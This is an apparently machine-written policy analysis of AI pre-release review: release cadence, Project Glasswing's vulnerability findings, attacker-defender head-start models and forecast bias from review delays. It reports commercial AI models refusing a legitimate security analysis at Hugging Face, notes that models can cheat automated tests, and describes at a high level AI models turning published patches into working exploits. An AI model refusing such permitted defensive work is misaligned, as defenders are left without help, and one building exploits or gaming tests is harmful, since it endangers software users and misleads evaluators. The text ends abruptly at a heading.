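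AI testers do a different job from the approval boards used for ordinary software, so they could be useful even if the boards are not. A board typically reads a description of a change, while a body such as CAISI runs the model and looks for specific dangers. A failure rate also counts every failure equally, so a review that prevented one disaster in 10,000 changes would barely lower it.

### Apple as an outside gatekeeper

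App stores are probably the closest software equivalent to government review, because a company can't release an ordinary iPhone app until Apple approves it. Good studies of whether app review makes updates larger or less frequent are hard to find. Firefox's schedule at least shows that software can be released very often even with an outside review.

Mozilla planned to send version 160.0 of its iPhone browser to Apple on 3 November and release it on 9 November. It planned to start preparing version 160.1 on 6 November, send it on 12 November and release it on 16 November. If Mozilla can't send a working version by the end of the submission day, it may miss that week's release. An app that Apple approves early still waits for its scheduled date, so the six days between submission and release of version 160.0 don't measure how quickly Apple reviews apps.

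Apple's review fits into Mozilla's weekly schedule partly because it is short and predictable. A review that took two weeks one time and two months the next would be much harder to fit in.

### How far does the comparison hold?

Mozilla can switch off an unfinished feature and release the rest of the browser on time. An AI developer has much less freedom to do this, because a new training run changes the whole model at once. If reviewers find that the model is dangerously good at hacking, the developer can't remove that skill the way Mozilla removes a feature. Safeguards such as Fable 5's classifiers can partly make up for this, but the skill is still in the model, and attackers can try to get around the safeguards to use it.

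Browser makers also test their products on the public. Khomh and colleagues cite one estimate that about 100,000 people used the earliest test version of Firefox, 1 million the next and 10 million the beta. An engineer gave much lower figures, 25,000 for the earliest version and 1.2 million for the beta. Anyone who wants a feature early can have it. A public beta of an AI model that might help someone build a weapon would defeat the purpose of the review, so AI developers have to rely on far fewer testers.

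Mistakes are easier to undo in ordinary software than in AI models. Mozilla releases an update to a quarter of desktop users first, and on iPhones it expands the release from 1% to 100% of users over a week, so it can stop if something goes wrong. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do much the same, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, although users may already have acted on the model's output. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a mistake in review does more harm and a longer review is easier to justify.

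Frequent smaller updates narrow the difference. Developers can improve a model with further post-training and release the result without starting a new pretraining run. Between February and June 2026, Anthropic's best public model improved by 7.5 ECI points, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in between, which made the largest single step about a third smaller than the total gain. Most of the improvement still came with the new underlying model.

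Frequent updates need tests that take little effort to run. Mozilla runs thousands of automated tests on every change, and its engineers told Khomh and colleagues that the first few six-week releases were painful because the automation wasn't ready. In the batching formula, automation lowers the fixed effort of each release. Automated tests of AI models are less trustworthy, since models can cheat on them. Reviewers who check each small update only against the last one could also miss a gradual change. Ten one-point updates add up to a larger improvement than any single release in Anthropic's 2026 series, even if none of the ten looks worth a full review.

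## Do larger jumps leave society less time to adapt?

Pre-release review can delay the arrival of a new AI capability and give people better warning of it, both of which should make adapting easier. It can also make the capability a larger step from what people had before, which should make adapting harder.

Review doesn't always have all three effects. A constant delay postpones every release without making any jump larger. If testers review a model in secret, the public gets it later with no warning. By contrast, the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview gave the public 63 days' warning before Fable 5 came out, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 gave 13 days.

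### Step size and warning

Suppose the public frontier rises by 2 points a month on average, and a hospital can adapt to 4 points a month by training staff, repairing its computer systems and rewriting its procedures. If new releases raise the frontier by 4 points every two months, the hospital catches up one month after each release. If they raise it by 8 points every four months, catching up takes two months. The hospital is behind half the time in both cases, but with the larger jumps it starts 8 points behind instead of 4, and its average shortfall doubles from 1 point to 2.

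Now suppose the hospital hears about each 8-point jump a month in advance. It can do half the work before the release and half in the month after, which cuts the average shortfall to 0.5 points. The warning more than makes up for the larger jump. But it is hard to prepare for a model that nobody at the hospital can try. If staff work at half speed until the release, the average shortfall is 1.1 points, slightly worse than with small jumps and no warning.

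Other assumptions could change the comparison. If being 8 points behind does more than twice as much harm as being 4 points behind, these averages understate the harm of large jumps. If every release takes some fixed effort to adapt to, whatever its size, large jumps look better, which is why some companies chose the version of Firefox with less frequent major updates. A hospital that can adapt to only 1 point a month will keep falling further behind, however small the steps are.

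No study seems to have measured how quickly schools, companies or security teams adapt to AI jumps of different sizes. This would be hard to study because developers may give the longest warnings before the largest jumps. The arguments for small steps and for early access therefore rest on models like this one and on evidence about how quickly particular fields respond.

### OpenAI's case for small steps

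OpenAI has long argued for "iterative deployment", or releasing gradually stronger models so that people can learn from each one before the next arrives. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company wrote that a gradual transition to AI systems generally smarter than humans would be better than a sudden one, because it would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening and to adapt the economy and the rules. Developers would also find faults while their models were still too weak to do much damage.

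Chief executive Sam Altman still held a version of this view in August 2026. In an interview transcribed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), he argued for improving safety through repeated real-world experience.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said these limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The proposal would require safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

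Under iterative deployment alone, a developer can release its next model whether or not anyone has adapted to the last one. The new proposal would delay the next step until safeguards are in place, and perhaps until people have caught up. Neither policy sets the size of a step, so the public could still see large jumps if the labs agreed to raise the limit in large, infrequent increases.

Small steps also have a weakness in computer security. If everyone gets each model on the same day, attackers get every improvement as soon as defenders do. The alternative is to give defenders each model first.

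### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives defenders early access to its Mythos models. After a month, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

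Mozilla has the clearest record of fixes. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In April it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in all, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 high or critical vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Patches for bugs this serious took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

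| | Found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' own software, first month (high or critical) | More than 10,000 | Not applicable | Not published |
| Firefox 150 (all severities) | 271 | Not applicable | 271 |
| Open source, by 22 May (high or critical) | 6,202, mostly unconfirmed | 530 | 75 |
| Open source, by 2 November (all severities) | 37,966, mostly unconfirmed | 5,087 | 629 |

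The November figures led to a dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes and called the result a staggering failure. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's figures and found that the 217 were only the cases marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public register. Anthropic's own total was 629, which is still only 12% of the vulnerabilities it had reported to maintainers.

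Many reports may also be wrong or trivial. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but that figure covers only the roughly 17% that outside firms had checked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

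VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. But the number would also be low if giving defenders a head start had worked, because they would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

Most of the benefit may be in software that outsiders can't check. In October, Anthropic said that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. Anthropic didn't give a matching number for fixes. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company released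 too little detail for anyone to judge its claims.

A stronger model does little to help defenders who have no time to fix vulnerabilities. In the spring, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says they moved quickly because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process. Finding flaws has meanwhile become cheap. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system and wrote patches for them, at a total cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each.

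### How much is a head start worth?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a head start as a race between an attacker and a defender. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the published patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it has.

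The attacker's route is shorter, so giving both sides a better model can increase the attacker's lead. The expected times below follow from the paper's weekly success rates. They cover a single flaw and leave out the possibility that the attacker works from the patch.

| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks to a working exploit | Weeks to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
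| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

The attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks when both sides switch to Mythos Preview, but the patch comes first if only the defender has it.

The full model covers 48 weeks and, in its main case, two flaws. It measures the defender's welfare mostly by the damage from attacks, counting one point of damage for each week an attacker exploits an unpatched flaw. If both sides get Mythos Preview at once, the defender's welfare is −13.22 and the attack frequency is 0.34. If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 throughout, welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. When Landolt and colleagues include the developer's cost of waiting, the best head start for the defender is 24 weeks. This gives up only a little of the benefit, with welfare at about −9.74 and attack frequency at 0.27.

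Defenders gain no advantage over attackers when neither has access to the AI model. A review that limits access to the developer and government testers therefore delays the danger without giving defenders a better tool. In this analysis, defenders gain an advantage only from trusted-partner access.

The result depends heavily on the attacker having nothing better than the previous model until the head start ends. Landolt and colleagues also assume a single defender who always has access and can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which they acknowledge overstates the defender's strength. They had five simulated experts, all GPT-5.1 with different instructions, estimate the weekly success rates from benchmark results. Early access was still the best policy in 80% to 95% of the random variations they tried.

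The 24-week figure is much less certain because it depends on a penalty for delay that Landolt and colleagues chose from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the whole period. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks. Mythos Preview's head start of 63 days was shorter than either, although Fable 5's safeguards kept most of the hacking ability from the public for longer.

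In the same model, larger improvements justify longer head starts. If a longer wait makes the developer skip a version, the next jump will be larger and may seem to justify an even longer wait. The model covers only one release at a time, so it can't show whether two small jumps would do less damage than one large one.

### Who has to wait?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops the assumption that attackers must wait for a model's release. A criminal group or a foreign government might steal the model, copy it by training on its answers, or use a rival's model instead. A small hospital may have none of these options. If capable attackers find a substitute sooner than most defenders do, withholding the model gives the attackers an advantage.

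A head start protects defenders only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders complete their repairs, *λ* the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *τ* the length of the head start. If both times are random, with constant rates, the chance of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>)

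In Commey's basic example, defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place, and attackers take about a year to find a substitute. These numbers are illustrative, but they give an idea of the effect different head starts might have.

| Head start | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 63 days | 33% |
| 24 weeks | 58% |
| No time limit | 72% |

The Chinese developer Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

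During a short head start, defenders' speed matters much more than how well the developer keeps the model from attackers. Doubling defenders' speed raises their chance of finishing within 63 days from 33% to 54%, while doubling the time attackers take to find a substitute raises it only to 34%. For longer head starts, rival models matter more. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, as Barry estimates, there is barely enough time for a 24-week head start, even if nobody steals the model.

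Commey also compares four release policies. In the basic example, the best policy is to keep a head start of 1.72 years and then release the model's weights with safeguards. It scores only slightly better than releasing them immediately (−1.067 against −1.112). Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3% and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend strongly on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. For example, controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide.

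The case for withholding is strongest when most of the danger comes from people with little skill or money. They have no good substitute for the model, so withholding it delays them. Safeguards may also deter them, even ones a skilled attacker could remove. Nobody has measured how much of the harm such people would cause, or how long defenders need to turn access to the model into working protection.

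Restrictions have already hampered defenders in at least one emergency. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the company's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Commey treats this as a single incident that doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

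Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access also gives AI companies influence over which defenders are protected first. Companies can reach more defenders by sharing a model's results without giving access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but can't ask it to write an attack.

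### Can software repairs keep up?

A published security fix can help attackers by showing them where the old version is weak. In October, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could use such fixes before users received them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model, GLM-5.3, attacked six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had only the information available on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

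GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. The model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had at most 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone with $1,000 could have done this. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the team reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed despite about another $100,000 of computing, although they might succeed with a stronger model or better instructions.

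Anthropic got similar results with Mythos Preview. Its *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model produced working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The model also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

Attackers may sometimes not even need the patch. In October, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol, public since July, found critical flaws in PHP, the software behind many websites. The developers planned to release the fix before announcing the flaws. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dan Lorenc's team heard something was coming and independently found the same flaw that night. The fix came out more than six hours earlier than planned. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) also describes a case in which a rumour was enough for an AI agent to find an exploit.

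A head start therefore becomes less useful as public models improve. Partners need time to fix what they find, but each fix they publish can help attackers who have only a public model. The software industry usually keeps a vulnerability secret for up to 90 days. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of 63 days to fix one, about 30 times as long as GLM-5.3 had for each attack. Faster updates shorten the dangerous period whatever the size of the next jump.

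### Schools, employers and law

Schools and other institutions change much more slowly than software. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released it, and dropped the ban in May. These decisions were quick for a large school system, but they covered only access to the website. Rewriting courses and exams takes at least a school year.

Lawmakers took even longer to adapt. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Leading models typically keep their lead for about seven weeks, so even a law passed quickly has to cover many generations of models.

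| Who responds | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Turning a published Firefox fix into an exploit | 12 to 48 hours |
| Software maintainers | Patching a serious bug found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks on average |
| Software companies | Repairing a known vulnerability | 63 days on average |
| Schools | New York City's first settled policy on ChatGPT | Under 6 months |
| Lawmakers | EU rules for general-purpose models, after ChatGPT | 33 months |

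Jump size probably matters most to people who can respond within weeks. A security team can deal with a small improvement before the next one arrives, but may be overwhelmed by several at once. A legislature that takes three years to respond will see about the same total change in that time whether it comes in ten steps or twenty. Such a legislature needs slower progress or years of warning, and a 30-day review doesn't provide either.

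Employers are somewhere in between. Altman said in the August interview that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected AI to disrupt the software industry quickly, but he was wrong about the speed. People kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. He was somewhat glad of this because it made the transition slower and smoother.

### Does slow adoption smooth the jumps?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI models from the slower work of building useful products and the even slower process of changing how organisations operate. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite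 a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

If adoption is slow, it spreads the effect of a sudden release over a long period. Suppose a new model is 8 points better than the last, and a twelfth of companies switch to it each month. The average capability in use rises by two-thirds of a point a month. If the same improvement came as two 4-point releases a couple of months apart, average capability would rise in almost the same way.

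But this smoothing works only for people who have to decide to adopt the model. When a developer replaces the model inside a product, existing users get the whole jump at once. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users. GPT-5 raised the public frontier by 2.5 ECI points, but many of those users had been using GPT-4o, a much weaker model from 2024, so their jump was far larger.

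Institutions can also face a new capability before they adopt it. A school may take a year to decide how teachers should use a model, but its pupils can use it for homework the evening it is released. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still be the target of an AI-assisted attack. Slow adoption by such institutions delays a new model's benefits more than its problems.

Even people who are willing to use a new model may need time to adapt to it. When OpenAI switched ChatGPT to GPT-5, it removed the older models from the menu, and many people complained that they had lost a tool they depended on. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying users so they could decide when to switch.

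## How does review delay affect outside forecasts?

Lawmakers and schools that need years of warning depend on forecasts, and most outside forecasts start from public models. A forecaster plots each leading model's score on a scale such as the ECI or METR's time horizon against its release date, then fits a line and extends it. Time horizons are plotted as logarithms, so that steady doubling gives a straight line. In its work on acceleration, Epoch AI fits several curves, such as a straight line and a hyperbola, and compares how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. This comparison can't detect a review delay, because the release dates for those scores are delayed too.

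### What a constant delay does

Suppose a lab's time horizon doubles every four months and each model spends three months in review. On release day, the lab's best internal model has a horizon about 1.7 times (2<sup>3/4</sup>) as long as the released model's. With a six-month delay, the factor is about 2.8 (2<sup>6/4</sup>). A four-month doubling time is realistic, since the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months.

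A constant delay makes the forecaster's line too low but not too flat. Let the logarithm of the lab's capability at time *t* be *a* + *bt*. A model released at time *t* is *D* months old, so its score is

*a* + *b*(*t* − *D*) = (*a* − *bD*) + *bt*

The slope is still *b*, but the whole line is lower by *bD*. If progress is accelerating, the slope is also out of date, because it shows how fast the lab was improving *D* months earlier.

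A hospital that wants to know when the public will get a certain capability can use the low line as it is, provided the delay stays the same. But for a government that wants to know when a lab will first have that capability, the line gives a date *D* months too late.

Forecasters could remove much of this bias by plotting each model at the date its developer froze it, even if some models spent longer in review than others. This would still miss whatever the lab had built since its last freeze, and labs rarely publish freeze dates.

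Correcting the date of only one model can make a forecast worse. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* interprets Claude Mythos Preview as a jump of more than eight months' progress in two months, and considers a scenario in which time horizons now double every month. Seven more doublings would take the horizon from 87 hours to 11,136, more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The post calls this unlikely. Anthropic began using Mythos on 24 February, only 19 days after it released Claude Opus 4.6, so a forecaster who dated Mythos from its first use but Opus 4.6 from its release would get an even steeper line. In September, the public frontier was still close to its trend of 14 ECI points a year.

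### When the delay changes

To an outside forecaster, a change in the review delay looks like a change in the speed of progress. In each row below, the lab's capability doubles every four months, and the forecaster compares a model frozen at the start of a year with one frozen at the end.

| Delay for the first model | Delay for the last model | Months between the two releases | Apparent doubling time |
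|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 12 | 4 months |
| 1 month | 4 months | 15 | 5 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 9 | 3 months |

The error grows as the forecaster extrapolates further ahead. Over the next two years, actual capability would grow 64-fold, but the forecaster would predict 28-fold growth in the second case and 256-fold growth in the third.

Less frequent releases make the estimated slope only slightly less precise. If ECI scores scatter around the trend by one point, a year of releases every two months gives the annual rate with a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 points for releases every four months. The larger effect is on how long it takes to notice that a trend has changed. A forecaster who wants three new models before believing in a change has to wait up to six months with releases every two months and up to a year with releases every four months,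 plus the review delay.

Even without a change in review, forecasters can't precisely date changes in the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that ECI growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October of that year. When the two dates differ by six months, a shift of a month or two in the typical review delay would be hard to detect.

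Review delay can also distort forecasts based on computing power. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) divide past growth in time horizons by past growth in computing power, then multiply the result by expected future growth in computing power. They acknowledge in a footnote that they ignore the delay between getting the chips and deploying a model. A constant delay wouldn't change their ratio, but a lengthening delay would lower it, and the error would carry into every later year of the forecast. This error would still be small compared with their main result. If OpenAI's computing power grows as the company projects, they expect AI that can succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029.

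### A real example: OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models as log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the loss of the 13 models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

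This could be a backlog of old improvements arriving together, in which case the underlying pace may hardly have changed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is true, but thinks it should be the default. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has caught up, and another year of data would probably settle the question.

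The dates are also inconsistent. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's chart dates models by release or evaluation. The released models are therefore plotted after their delays, while the one internal model is plotted with almost no delay. A line drawn through all of them will be too steep at the end. Cotra and Denain left the internal model out of their fit.

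The internal model's loss gives an idea of the hidden lead. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same month. At the recent rate, that difference equals 2.2 months of progress.

Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. The forecast date at which OpenAI would reach 0.70 depends on the forecaster's starting point and slope.

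| Starting model | At the rate since February 2026 | At the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (public) | April 2027 | August 2029 |
| Internal model | February 2027 | May 2028 |

Using the public model makes the forecast about two months late if the recent rate continues. Getting the rate wrong matters far more.

### A widening lead at Anthropic

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and included figures for three unreleased models. 机器之心 reported the scores below, which are on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

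| Month in 2026 | New public model | Score | Internal model's score | Internal lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

From August to November, the public models improved by 4.8 points and the internal ones by 10.5. An outsider with only the public scores would have seen less than half of the improvement. The internal model from September was already better than the one the public got in November.

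Three pairs of models is a small sample, and some internal models may be experiments that Anthropic never meant to release. Anthropic's recent release pause could explain the widening lead, but so could faster progress with no change in the delay.

The choice of models also affects the estimated rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws a METR chart of Anthropic's progress with different sets of models, such as public models only or Opus models only. METR rejected the idea that Mythos was only a one-off jump. dprkay found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well, which is a smaller acceleration than METR's rough doubling. dprkay also put the recent trend at 29 points a year, and at that rate the 6.9-point lead in November equals nearly three months of progress.

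### What outsiders learn without a release

Developers sometimes publish test results for a model they are withholding from the public. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview about six weeks after it began using the model, so forecasters could add those results to their charts long before Fable 5 came out.

Companies also have to tell investors about important developments. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, with a securities filing the company made the next day. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, though it was uncertain. In the filing, the company said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both can be true. A reader who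 saw only the system card would have missed the company's view of where its research was heading.

Evaluators with inside access can report on models that outsiders can't test, but the developer may control what they publish. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to keep other developers from using the details to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which ones relied on evidence it couldn't show.

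Sometimes the public sees a model's results before it can use the model. In the summer of 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that OpenAI would not release that model for months, although the company launched GPT-5 in August. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. gw guesses that the Navier–Stokes solution came from GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. If so, outsiders saw what the model could do about two months before they could use it.

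### Why successes are a biased sample

A proof shows that some model could solve that problem by that date, but not how many other problems the model failed on, how many attempts it needed or how much computing power the lab used. If a lab tries 500 problems and announces only the 20 it solves, outsiders can't tell its model from one that solved 20 out of 40.

The same bias affects ordinary test scores. Suppose ten internal models are equally good, and each measured score has a random error of about one ECI point. If the lab publishes only the highest score, it will be about 1.5 points too high on average. At 14 points a year, that error is equivalent to more than a month of progress.

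Mathematical results are also unusual because experts or a computer can check them. The developer of a model that was just as impressive at managing a company would have no comparable result to announce, so forecasts based on announcements will give more weight to skills that are easy to verify.

Secrecy can bias the sample the other way. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI kept its o1 reasoning model secret for ten months. Labs may be least willing to announce advances that rivals could copy. Forecasters can therefore treat a published result as a minimum for the lab's best performance on that kind of task, but they shouldn't add it to a trend line of systematic tests.

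### How did forecasters do in 2026?

Most outside forecasts predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from a panel and other sources, including his own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
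| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both tests. AI's progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

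Release delay explains little of the forecasting error. The forecasters were predicting scores that would come mostly from public models, so a constant delay would have affected the old data and the outcomes equally. Delays would have had to shrink by eight months to explain the error in the time horizon forecasts, and there is no sign of that. Todd instead blames two mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 10% to 20% on a test is as easy as going from 2% to 4%.

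Forecasts of release dates would be a better test of how delay misleads outsiders, but nobody seems to have scored a set of them and published the results.

In February, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). It later raised this estimate to about 75%. In August, the group began relying less on time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It added two signals, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. The speedup partly reflects unreleased models, so review delay affects it less. Revenue comes from models on sale, so it has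 the same delay as public scores.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings to estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. The estimated speedup was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, while public measures were behind it. These two comparisons measure different things, but the contrast shows how much a forecast can depend on evidence from inside a lab.

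All the group's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Previously, even the most optimistic of them gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

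Much of this is based on one company and a heavily redacted report. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true overall rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true rate is near the bottom of that range, the revision was probably too large.

The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

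### How much more do insiders know?

Buck, who writes for Redwood Research, estimates that working at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, would help him make AI go well about as much as knowing now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. His estimate was close to the median answer of the company staff he asked.

The estimate is for someone who already talks to lab researchers and hears rumours, so an ordinary forecaster is probably further behind. Buck thinks the most important private information is how companies train models to behave safely and how their staff respond to evidence of problems, followed by new models' capabilities and lastly technical secrets. An employee knows mainly about their own company and has to wait for news of its rivals like everyone else.

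The figure is close to the hidden leads of two to three months that OpenAI's loss and Anthropic's scores imply. That may be a coincidence, since Buck is valuing many kinds of information, not only capability.

Buck expects the advantage to shrink as long as competition forces companies to release models quickly. It could grow again if one company pulled far enough ahead to keep its best models for its own research. Anthropic's widening lead in the autumn may be an early sign of this, though its release pause is a simpler explanation.

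### Anthropic's proposal for measuring capabilities

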